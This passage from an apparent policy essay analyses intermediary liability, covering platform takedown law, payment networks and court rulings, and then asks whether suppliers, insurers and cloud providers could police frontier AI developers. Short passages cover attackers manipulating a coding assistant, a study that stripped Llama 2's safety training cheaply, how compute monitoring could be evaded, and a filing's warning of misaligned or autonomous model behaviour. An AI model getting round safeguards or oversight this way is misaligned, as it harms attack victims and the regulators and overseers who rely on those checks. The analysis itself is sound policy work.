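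Refusing these patients can do more harm than an ordinary lost sale. Opioid prescribing in the United States peaked around 2012, but overdose deaths kept rising as people turned to heroin and illegal fentanyl. In Cabell County, the annual rate of fatal overdoses rose from 16.6 per 100,000 people in 2001 to 213.9 in 2017. A dependent patient whose pharmacy stops supplying pills may buy something stronger from a dealer, and blocking buprenorphine removes one of the best ways to prevent that. Distributors could reduce the risk by setting separate limits for buprenorphine and by asking a pharmacy about new clinics before cutting its order. Masters had promised that kind of investigation in 2009.

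## What happens when online services answer for what their users do?

An online service that deletes a lawful post loses perhaps a fraction of a cent in advertising, even less than a drug distributor loses by blocking a lawful order. If services had to pay for all the harm their users' posts cause, they could protect themselves cheaply by deleting anything that drew a complaint. American and European lawmakers have dealt with this problem differently.

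### Immunity and takedown

Congress responded to the 1995 ruling against Prodigy with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996), which bars treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else posts. It also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Spier and Van Loo note that the act's stated aims included preserving a "vibrant and competitive free market" on the internet.

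In April 1995, days after a bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, someone posted messages on America Online (AOL) advertising T-shirts that joked about the attack. The messages gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts. He received abusive calls and death threats, at one point about every two minutes. AOL took down the first message after he complained, but more appeared, and he sued AOL for acting too slowly. In Zeran v. America Online (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected AOL even after it knew about the messages. The judges reasoned that if a complaint were enough to make a service liable, the service would have to investigate every complaint at once and would usually find it safer to delete the post. Zeran never found out who had posted the messages. Most courts adopted the appeals court's reading, so victims can normally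 sue only the person who posted, if they can find them.

Section 230 does not cover intellectual property. For copyright, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 protects a service that stores users' files if it promptly removes a file when the copyright owner sends a notice. The user can send a counter-notice, and the service restores the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim may have to pay damages.

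Under the EU's Digital Services Act, fully in force since February 2024, a hosting service similarly loses its protection if it knows about illegal content of any kind and fails to act promptly. Hosting services must also give reasons to users whose posts they remove, and all but the smallest platforms must consider appeals and suspend people who keep sending baseless complaints. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the wider risks that their systems create, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide revenue. Its first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges and failures over advertising records and researchers' access to data, not for failing to remove illegal posts.

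### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

The United States has since adopted notice and takedown for intimate images shared without the subject's consent. The Take It Down Act became law in May 2025 and immediately made it a crime to knowingly publish such images, including synthetic ones, as IAPP's *Take It Down Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement* explains. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, along with any identical copies they know of.

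The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces the removal rule. The week before the deadline, its chairman wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, and the agency opened a website for complaints (FTC, 2026). The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) advises platforms to make requests easy to track, such as by numbering them and sending updates. The FTC then warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). In September, the FTC was still inviting complaints about platforms that had missed the deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). These steps do not measure how often platforms comply,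 or how often they remove a lawful image to be safe.

The act makes it easy to get a lawful image removed. A platform that removes one in good faith is immune from lawsuits over the removal, and the act neither provides for counter-notices nor penalises false requests. For most intimate images this seems reasonable, since removing one by mistake usually does little harm, while leaving one up can do a great deal. The greater risk is that people will use the process to remove other images, such as an embarrassing news photograph, and that platforms with 48 hours to decide will not look closely.

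### Why services remove lawful posts

Jack Balkin, in *Free Speech and Hostile Environments* (1999), called this kind of over-refusal collateral censorship. The state makes one person liable for what another says, and that person silences the speaker to avoid liability. Felix Wu's *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* (2011) traced the problem to a difference in incentives. An author who cares about an article may risk a lawsuit to publish it, but the service that carries it gains almost nothing from that one article and has no reason to share the risk. Wu concluded that immunity should apply only where this danger exists, so a company whose role is closer to the author's should not have it.

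Hamdani (2002), in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs*, gives the example of Yale University, which the rock group Metallica sued in April 2000 because students were using its network to copy music through Napster, a file-sharing service. Yale immediately blocked Napster. Students could no longer use it for any purpose, lawful or not, while Yale, which provided their internet access for free, lost nothing itself.

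Suppose a service must choose whether to leave up, remove or check a post that has a 5% chance of being unlawful. If the post is unlawful, it will cost its victim $10,000. If it is lawful, it is worth $800 to its author and readers. The service earns $1 from it in advertising and can pay a reviewer $2 to find out whether it is lawful. For everyone together, leaving the post up is worth $260 on average (95% × $800 − 5% × $10,000), removing it is worth nothing, and checking it first is worth $758 (95% × $800 − $2). The table gives the service's own average gain or loss from each choice.

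| Rule | Leave it up | Remove it | Check first | What the service does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | +$1.00 | $0 | −$1.05 | leaves it up |
| Liability for the whole harm | −$499.00 | $0 | −$1.05 | removes it |
| Liability for 1/800 of the harm | +$0.38 | $0 | −$1.05 | leaves it up |
| Liability for the whole harm, and $2 for each wrongful removal | −$499.00 | −$1.90 | −$1.05 | checks it |

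A service that is liable for the whole harm will remove any post with more than a 0.01% chance of being unlawful, even though removing an unchecked post benefits society as a whole only if that chance is above 7.4%. The service also has no reason to check, because a reviewer costs more than the post earns. Its behaviour changes only when it loses something by removing a post wrongly. The EU's rules on giving reasons for removals and allowing appeals may have this effect, because each appeal takes up staff time.

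The third row of the table illustrates one of Hamdani's three proposals: keep strict liability but reduce the penalty. The service receives about 1/800 of the post's value, so it should bear about 1/800 of the harm. Hamdani warns that this works only where a service loses money on each item it removes. Yale earned nothing from its students' downloads, so any penalty would have led it to block them. The other two proposals are to regulate the terms between services and their users, and to have lawmakers or courts decide how much monitoring a service must do.

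Some scholars expected competition to keep services from deleting too much, because users would leave those that did. Hamdani thinks this is true of some markets. Auction sites charge a percentage of the sale price, so they lose a commission when they remove a lawful listing. But a free forum and one of its users will not negotiate over a single post, because it would be more trouble than the post is worth to either of them.

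### How often takedown requests are wrong

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, is the largest study of copyright notices. They reviewed by hand a random sample of 1,826 takedown requests from the more than 108 million that a public archive had received over six months in 2013. In 4.2% of the sample, the material complained of was not the copyrighted work, which suggests about 4.5 million mistaken requests in the whole set. Another 28.4% were questionable for other reasons, such as a vague description of the work or a possible fair use defence.

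Automated systems sent most of these requests, and nearly all of them went to Google's web search, so the results reflect large companies' software more than individual complaints. In a smaller sample of requests to Google's image search, more of which came from individuals, a higher share raised questions, about 70%. One prolific sender accounted for many of these, but the share was still more than a third without that sender. The reviewers judged the requests, not Google's responses, so these figures don't show how much lawful material Google removed. Urban and colleagues also interviewed services. Some said that they removed material despite doubts because they feared liability, and that users hardly ever sent counter-notices.

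In 2004 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom tested how internet providers respond to copyright complaints. It posted a text by the nineteenth-century writer Multatuli, long out of copyright, on sites hosted by ten providers, then complained to each in the name of an invented copyright society. Seven removed the text, although the complaint was easy to disprove. Ten providers are too few to give a reliable rate.

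### What happened when Congress narrowed the immunity

FOSTA, a law enacted in April 2018, made an exception to Section 230 for sex trafficking. It allowed victims to bring some civil claims that Section 230 had blocked, let states bring certain prosecutions, and made it a federal crime to run a website with intent to promote prostitution. Its main target was Backpage, a classified advertising site that courts had repeatedly protected.

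Federal agents used existing criminal laws to seize Backpage five days before the president signed the bill. Other services reacted before anyone had sued them. Craigslist closed its personal ads section in March 2018 and blamed the bill. Few of those ads are likely to have involved trafficking, but Craigslist would have had to find the ones that did to keep the section open.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2021 that prosecutors had used the new crime only once in almost three years and that no victim had won damages under the law's provision for civil recovery. The market for commercial sex had scattered, partly to sites based abroad, and investigators found it harder to gather evidence. Hacking//Hustling, which campaigns for sex workers, surveyed a small number of them in 2020, and about a third of the online respondents reported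 more violence from clients. That figure is weak evidence because the respondents were volunteers and the organisation opposed the law. Backpage closed within a week of FOSTA becoming law, so it is also impossible to say how much of any change FOSTA caused.

### The argument for more liability

Spier and Van Loo argue that economics no longer supports a broad immunity, if it ever did. The people who cause harm online often cannot pay for it. Many victims, like the bank in the Prodigy case, are not the platform's customers. Platforms also earn money from the attention that harmful posts attract, and automated tools have made monitoring more feasible. Their examples include merchants who sold toys with dangerous levels of lead on Amazon and social media users who circulated fake explicit images of Taylor Swift.

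Spier and Van Loo compare online services' immunity to the one that manufacturers enjoyed after an English court ruled in 1842 that the maker of a faulty mail coach owed nothing to the injured driver. Strict liability for defective products replaced that protection in the 1960s, after decades of scholarship. To address the fear that liability stifles innovation, they cite a 2017 study of medical devices by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, which found that on average high liability increased demand for safer technology more than it discouraged inventors.

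The comparison suits marketplaces better than forums. Amazon takes a share of each sale, so like Hamdani's auction site it loses income when it removes a lawful product. A forum loses almost nothing when it deletes a post. A laboratory can also measure the lead in a toy, but a forum has no such test for defamation. Automated tools do not remove this difference. They are good at finding exact copies of an image already identified, which is all the Take It Down Act requires of them, but many of the takedown requests that troubled Urban and colleagues came from software that had matched the wrong material.

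### Cutting off the spammers' banks

A service can be a better gatekeeper when wrongdoers need it to get paid. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues looked for the weakest point in the business of selling fake medicines, counterfeit watches and pirated software through spam email. Over three months they collected close to a billion web addresses from spam, visited the sites, and bought goods from many of the sellers to see which banks took the money. The sellers could replace a web address or a hosting company quickly and cheaply, but a handful of banks handled the payments for about 95% of the goods advertised in the spam. A seller that lost its bank account could need days or weeks to open another, if it could find a bank that would take it.

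*Priceless* (2012), by Damon McCoy and colleagues, describes what happened when trademark owners targeted the banks that handled payments for goods advertised by spam. A buyer placed a test order, the payment record identified the seller's bank, and the trademark owner complained to Visa or Mastercard. The card networks' rules forbid illegal sales, and a network can fine a bank that breaks them, so banks closed many of the accounts. Some of the organisations behind the spam shut down or stopped selling the brands whose owners complained. One seller wrote on a forum that Visa was "burning us with napalm". Other sellers began screening their customers for test buyers and lost genuine sales as a result.

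The strategy met most of the conditions Kraakman set out. Few banks were willing to serve these sellers, and customers abroad had hardly any other convenient way to pay. The trademark owner already knew the goods were fake, so the bank didn't have to investigate. A bank lost fees by closing an account, but it risked fines and its place in the card network by keeping it open. The study shows that sellers lost money, but it doesn't show that people received less spam as a result. Police and technology companies were also dismantling the networks of infected computers that sent it.

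Card networks have also cut off customers who were not selling counterfeits. In December 2010 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks, which had published secret American diplomatic cables, although no court had found that it had broken the law. In December 2020 Visa and Mastercard stopped payments to Pornhub after the *New York Times* reported that it hosted videos of child abuse. Within days Pornhub removed all videos from unverified users, about 10 million. Many were presumably lawful, but checking them would have taken far longer than deleting them. In 2015 a federal appeals court ordered the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, to stop pressing card companies to drop Backpage, because he was using them to suppress speech that he had no authority to ban.

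### Is it enough that the service knew?

Victims have also asked courts to treat services as accomplices. The Supreme Court case *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub, where a gunman for ISIS, the Islamic State terrorist group, killed 39 people. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a law that lets victims of terrorism claim damages from anyone who aids and abets it by knowingly providing substantial assistance. They alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and had done too little to stop it.

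The court held unanimously that these allegations did not establish that the companies had aided and abetted ISIS in the attack. Aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and the companies had treated ISIS much as they treated billions of other users. The family did not allege that the gunman had used the platforms to plan the attack, and it identified no legal duty to cut off customers who use a service for illegal ends. The court added that breaking such a duty would not by itself amount to aiding the attack. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* notes that the justices resolved a companion case against Google on the same ground, so they never reached the Section 230 question they had agreed to decide.

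A supplier that works closely with one client has less protection. A few months after Taamneh, a federal appeals court let a trafficking victim sue the software company Salesforce, which had allegedly sold Backpage customised software and advice that helped it grow. The trafficking law covers anyone who knowingly benefits from a venture they should have known was engaged in trafficking, which is much easier for a victim to prove than aiding and abetting.

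In the Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the music companies had far more specific evidence of what the service knew. Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for the music companies sent it 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that someone had used to share music illegally. Cox said it warned subscribers, then suspended them, and considered ending their service after 13 notices. Sony pointed out that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement it was told about. Both claims could be true if most households stopped after a warning and Cox did little about the rest.

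A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion from Cox, an internet provider, for 10,017 works, or almost $100,000 each. At that rate, a provider would do better to disconnect a household that pays $1,000 a year once the chance of liability for even one more song exceeded 1%. Cox could not tell who in a household or a coffee shop had copied the music, so disconnecting an account would have cut off everyone who shared it.

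The Supreme Court reversed the decision against Cox in March 2026. It held that a service provider is contributorily liable for a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or that the service was tailored to it. Grokster could be liable because it had promoted its software for illegal copying. Cox was not liable because it had discouraged copying and people use internet access for many lawful purposes.

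Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable, because the plaintiffs could not prove that it had meant to help anyone infringe. But she thought the majority had needlessly ruled out other grounds of liability, including aiding and abetting. The DMCA protects internet providers only if they have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. If a provider that knows about infringement faces no liability, it has little need for that protection, as Cox's lawyer conceded at the hearing. In Sotomayor's example, a customer tells a provider that he needs a new connection because a more scrupulous company cut him off for years of piracy, and under the majority's rule the provider can sell him one without risking liability.

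The ruling may also weaken takedown by services that store files, since a notice gives them knowledge of infringement and the court held that knowledge alone is not enough for liability. These services still have some reason to comply, because they can control what they store more directly than Cox could control its subscribers, and because the ruling did not change the separate rule that makes a company liable when it profits directly from infringement it could have stopped.

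The majority wrote that when Congress wants to make one person liable for another's wrong, it ordinarily says so expressly. The opinion cited Central Bank of Denver, which had ended investors' suits for aiding securities fraud. Congress has expressly imposed duties on drug distributors and, through the Take It Down Act, on platforms. A company that sells a general service to the public and has no such duty can now usually keep serving a customer it knows is breaking copyright law.

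## Which outside parties can an AI developer not do without?

Cox sold internet access to anyone who paid, much as a power company sells electricity and Nvidia sells chips. If courts reason about AI as the Supreme Court did about copyright, such suppliers will rarely be liable, unless a legislature expressly makes them so, for the conduct of frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. Kraakman would have legislatures enlist gatekeepers only where punishing the wrongdoer is not enough, and the largest AI developers are rich enough to be worth suing directly.

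### How much harm could a developer pay for?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its finances this autumn so it could sell shares to the public. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised another $107.3 billion in November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That comes to about $239 billion.

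The White House estimated that NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage worldwide. Anthropic could pay for an attack of that size with 4% of its cash. David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion, counting lost lives and health as well as lost income. That is 67 times Anthropic's cash. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic listed the design of biological weapons among the possible misuses of AI.

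Victims might not get all of the cash either. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. If it went bankrupt, suppliers with broken contracts would claim alongside the victims. If a developer with $240 billion owed victims $1 trillion and suppliers $400 billion, and the money were divided in proportion to what each was owed, each would get about 17 cents on the dollar.

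The limit also affects what a developer does before any disaster. Suppose a safety measure costs $5 billion and cuts the chance of a $16 trillion harm by one in a thousand. The measure is worth $16 billion to the public. But Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the price of its November offering, and its owners can lose no more than that. The measure is worth only $1.1 billion to them, so they would do better to skip it. If the harm were $10 billion, the owners' interest and the public's would be the same.

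Ordinary liability should therefore deter harms of tens of billions of dollars, if victims can prove their case. It should deter larger harms at Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, earns more than $100 billion a year in profit. No developer could pay for a harm of many trillions of dollars, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction.

### Negligence or strict liability for developers?

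In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main liability rule for companies that build general-purpose models, partly because a developer captures only some of a model's benefits. Suppose a model is worth $10 billion, of which the developer earns $1 billion, and it causes $2 billion of harm that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Strict liability would make the release unprofitable even though society would be $8 billion better off with it, while a negligence rule would leave it profitable.

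The two rules also differ over misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had manipulated Anthropic's coding tool to attack about 30 targets and had succeeded against a few, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Under strict liability for misuse, Anthropic would pay even if the hackers had got past safeguards that any expert would have approved.

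Under negligence law, a victim would have to prove carelessness, which is hard because the evidence is inside the company. Ramakrishnan would therefore let a case go to a jury without further proof when a model does something that closely resembles a crime, or clearly falls short of the safety people are entitled to expect. He would also let victims recover for some financial and emotional injuries that negligence law often excludes.

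Gabriel Weil, another law professor, prefers strict liability combined with punitive damages. He wants courts to increase the damages in smaller cases to account for the risk of disasters nobody could pay for. If a type of failure caused 1,000 minor incidents for every $1 trillion disaster, courts would add $1 billion to the damages for each minor incident. But nobody knows the real ratio. The Supreme Court also held in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation will rarely be constitutional, so courts could usually add less than $10 million for an incident that did $1 million of damage.

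Ramakrishnan's deeper worry about both rules is that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, much as Arlen found that it can discourage companies from monitoring their employees. Since the public relies on developers to discover these risks, he concludes that the government or neutral outside experts need the power to check the developers' work in advance.

Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic, alleging that it and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Tort law normally requires an injury, so a suit over what a model could do will be difficult to win.

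### Who makes its own inputs

A developer needs specialised chips, data centres, electricity and money, and may also want insurance. The five largest American developers obtain these inputs in different ways.

| Developer | Chips | Data centres | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | designs its own and also buys Nvidia's | owns most | its own profits |
| Meta | buys most, designs some | owns most, rents some | its own profits and borrowing |
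| xAI | buys Nvidia's | builds its own and rents capacity to Anthropic | its parent company, SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 |
| OpenAI | buys or rents most, and has worked on a design with Broadcom | rents most | private investors |
| Anthropic | rents Google's, Amazon's and Nvidia's | rents most | public shareholders, private investors and its own suppliers |

Google is the AI developer closest to supplying itself. It trains its Gemini models in its own data centres, on chips it designed. If the law required companies that rent out computing power to refuse dangerous customers, Google's cloud business would have no outside customer to refuse when Google trained a model, and the same executives would control both the supplier and the developer. A legislature could extend the duty to in-house computing, but then it would be regulating the developer directly.

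Anthropic depends much more on outsiders. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic will pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion "regardless of actual usage". Two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, could together receive up to $86 billion, and Hindustan Times puts the deal with SpaceX's AI business at up to $120.5 billion. These deals total up to $458.5 billion, and the largest makes up just over a quarter. Losing one supplier would hurt Anthropic badly for a time but would probably not stop it.

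Most of these suppliers also have a stake in Anthropic's success. Amazon and Google each own shares worth more than $100 billion, and in November Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC together bought another $26 billion of shares privately. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a financing vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle owes about $35 billion. Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of that and would have to cover it if Anthropic stopped paying.

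A supplier that owns shares in an AI developer has a reason to prevent a disaster as well as a reason to keep selling. Suppose Amazon believed that refusing to serve Anthropic would cut the value of a $100 billion stake by a fifth, and that a disaster would make the stake worthless. Even without counting its cloud contract, Amazon would do better to refuse only if the chance of disaster were above 20%. Below that, it would rather persuade Anthropic to change course, but its shares carry almost no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic partners, and a single founders' share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

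Some suppliers are also competitors. Google, Microsoft and Amazon offer their own models, and SpaceX owns xAI. A refusal from a rival might be a safety decision or an attempt to damage a competitor, and a regulator would struggle to tell which. Anthropic could also lose customers if Amazon or Google refused to work with it, since their platforms brought in 47% of its 2025 revenue, according to a Reuters report in 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* (2026).

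### Chip makers

Google designs its own AI chips but still depends on outside factories to make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the advanced AI chips that Google, Nvidia, AMD and Amazon design. TSMC relies on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind. If TSMC or ASML refused to cooperate, any American developer would find it hard to replace them.

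ASML and TSMC don't know much about what AI developers do. ASML sells to chip factories and may never deal with an AI developer. TSMC knows a chip's design but not who will use it or for what. In 2024 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, found a TSMC-made component in an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company that TSMC was not allowed to supply. The component apparently came through another Chinese company, Sophgo, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. Nvidia often knows the final customer when it sells to a large developer, but it doesn't normally see what the chips compute.

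*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) lists seven kinds of company or person a law could target, from chip makers to users, and notes that interventions further up the supply chain are blunter. TSMC could not refuse to make chips for one Google model without also withholding the chips that run Google's other services. The refusal would also take effect slowly, because the developer would keep the chips it already had. A developer that had been doubling its stock of chips every year would still have half of its planned capacity a year after the refusal, which is enough to go on training models like its latest one.

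TSMC and Nvidia would gain nothing commercially by refusing to supply a developer. They would lose large orders, and since November they have owned shares in one of the developers they would be policing.

### Export rules and chip tracking

American export law already makes chip sellers gatekeepers for sales of advanced AI chips to China. Since October 2022, they have needed a licence to send the most advanced ones there, though the government has changed several times which chips this covers. The Commerce Department publishes red flags for exporters, such as a buyer whose business doesn't fit the product. Civil liability is strict, and the maximum fine is generally twice the value of the sale.

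A seller with a 70% profit margin would still gain from an illegal sale if the chance of paying the maximum fine were below 35%. The department can also bar a company from exporting, which would ruin Nvidia but means little to a reseller that smugglers created for a few shipments. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case over at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and alleged that the smugglers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

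The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. Nvidia has opposed building remote shut-off switches into chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. Tracking would make smuggling harder and help honest sellers who cannot follow a chip through several resellers. But it would not affect an American developer using chips in a licensed data centre in Texas, because those chips are where they are supposed to be, regardless of what they are used to train.

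### Electricity

A utility knows how much power a data centre uses but not which model is being trained there. American utilities generally have to serve customers in their territory without undue discrimination, so a power company that cut off a developer over AI safety would probably break the law. A developer can also generate its own power. When xAI opened its first Memphis data centre in 2024, the grid could not yet supply enough electricity, so the company brought in gas turbines.

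Local governments have more freedom to refuse, since they can deny planning permission. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic told investors political opposition to data centres had "become more organized and coordinated across jurisdictions". The usual objections are to noise, water use and electricity bills. A town that rejects a data centre may push the project elsewhere, and it has to decide years before anyone can test the models that will run there.

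### Selling shares to the public

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft registration statement to the SEC on 1 June 2026, filed publicly on 26 October and began trading on 19 November. It sold $81.3 billion of shares at $83 each, the largest initial public offering on record. OpenAI has not listed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026 as "ill-advised" amid concerns about AI safety, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). OpenAI could have submitted a draft without the public knowing, as Anthropic did.

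Anthropic's 22 underwriters could in principle owe investors up to $81.3 billion under Section 11 if the offering document contained a material falsehood. Their defence depends on having reasonably investigated everything in the document outside the audited accounts, including what Anthropic wrote about safety. Anthropic warned that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". A careful bank would ask whether any already had, because a warning can mislead investors if it describes something that has happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Alphabet on that theory, after the company repeated general warnings about privacy without disclosing a flaw it had found in its social network. The bank would have reason to read incident reports, question safety staff and compare Anthropic's account of its testing with the test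 results.

The auditor has a narrower responsibility. It must examine whether Anthropic's revenue is real and whether the company has recorded lawsuit losses that are probable and can be estimated, but it does not have to test Anthropic's models.

Under Section 11, banks can sell shares in a dangerous company as long as the offering document describes the danger. Nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page filing is about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic tells the public much less about the risks to everyone other than investors, and calls for a second prospectus. SEC staff can press a company to support its claims or expand its discussion of risk, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) explains, but the SEC does not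 judge whether the company's products are safe. Investors have no Section 11 claim unless the shares fall below the price they paid, and they cannot claim more than the offering price.

Developers can also raise money without a public offering. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June, before it listed. The $26 billion it raised from its suppliers in November was a private placement, which Section 11 does not cover.

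### Insurers

Insurers can act as gatekeepers only for risks they are able to cover, and an AI developer's largest risks may be too big for them. Insurers lose money when a client causes harm, so they can demand safety measures before agreeing to cover the client. Factory owners in the nineteenth century let boiler insurers inspect their equipment for this reason. But Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of the whole insurance industry. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* (2026) adds that the company described the market for AI cover as new and said that it might not find cover on reasonable terms, or at all.

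Some insurers want the option to refuse cover for AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. These exclusions mostly affect ordinary businesses that use AI. In October 2025, the newspaper reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of its sources disputed the figure. Cover of $300 million would pay for 3% of the damage from an attack like NotPetya.

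Insurers cannot stop an AI developer by refusing to cover it, because no general law requires developers to be insured. A legal requirement might resemble the one for nuclear power. American reactor owners must buy about $500 million of private insurance per site and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, which together provide roughly $16 billion. Congress capped the industry's liability at that level, so victims of a larger accident would depend on Congress for further compensation.

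If AI developers had to buy insurance, insurers could question them and charge more if the answers were bad. The effect would depend on how much cover was required. An insurer liable for at most $1 billion has good reason to check a developer's defences against ordinary cyberattacks, but no more reason to worry about a $16 trillion disaster than about a $1 billion one. Insurers also have few past losses to help them price rare disasters, so they might charge careful and careless developers much the same.

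### Foreign suppliers and open models

Most of the companies a legislature might enlist are in the United States or allied countries. China has its own cloud companies, and Huawei designs AI chips that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC can make, though export controls have limited the chips' quality and quantity. An American developer with hundreds of billions of dollars of contracts at home could not easily move to Chinese suppliers, and its own government would probably stop it. Smaller wrongdoers could move more easily, because they need much less computing power and can rent it in many countries.

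A developer planning misconduct may not need to train a model. Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of some of their models. Anyone with a copy can run the model privately and modify it. In a 2023 paper, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of the safety training from the largest of Meta's Llama 2 chat models with one processor and less than $200. No chip maker, utility or insurer would notice a project that small, and a cloud company would have trouble distinguishing it from thousands of ordinary ones.

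A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, and it may earn little or nothing from each copy. Strict liability for every later misuse could therefore stop open releases, including those that mostly help researchers and small companies. Ramakrishnan counts open release among the activities that product liability law has trouble covering, along with models that a developer uses only inside its own company. An outsider could block an open model only before its release.

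## Can cloud providers block dangerous AI training?

A developer that rents its chips depends on their owner throughout a training run, which can last for months, and the owner could cut off its access at any point. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments use this dependence. It argued that governments had begun to regulate frontier developers but relied largely on what the developers reported about themselves. A compute provider, a company that rents out the computing power used to train and run AI models, could check those reports and refuse to serve a developer that broke the rules.

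Under the proposal, providers would protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers are doing and enforce the rules. They already guard their buildings and networks. Heim and colleagues think this is enough to stop opportunistic thieves if the customer is careful too, but not hackers working for a state. Providers also keep detailed records to bill their customers, and these could help investigators find out who trained a model that later caused harm.

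Verification takes more work, because the provider has to compare what a customer declares with what the chips are doing. A developer might claim to be training several small models, which it need not report, when it is really training one large one. Enforcement can range from slowing a customer's work during an investigation to closing its account. Providers would become gatekeepers under a law that Heim and colleagues suggest, which could forbid them to host a training run above a certain size until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

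### What a provider can see

Compute providers promise not to read their customers' code and data, and they normally design their systems so that they can't. They still learn a lot from running the machines.

| Information | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details, internet addresses | yes | much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | yes | hardly at all |
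| Power use, traffic between machines | yes | partly, by working less efficiently |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | some do | partly, by working less efficiently |
| Code, training data, training settings | no | the provider doesn't see it |

In 2024 a frontier training run was easy to recognise from the outside. It used tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, exchanged data between them in regular patterns, and sent or received little internet traffic. Software trained on chip measurements from a research computer at MIT could tell ten kinds of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that commercial data centres are more varied, and that a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an honest customer to a regulator.

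A provider can reduce such mistakes by checking only its largest customers. Suppose it hosts 1,000 jobs, 10 of them frontier runs, and its software classifies 95% of jobs correctly. The software will flag about 59 jobs, only nine or ten of them frontier runs. If the provider first excludes every customer with fewer than 10,000 chips, leaving 20 jobs that include all 10 frontier runs, the software will flag about ten jobs, nearly all of them frontier runs.

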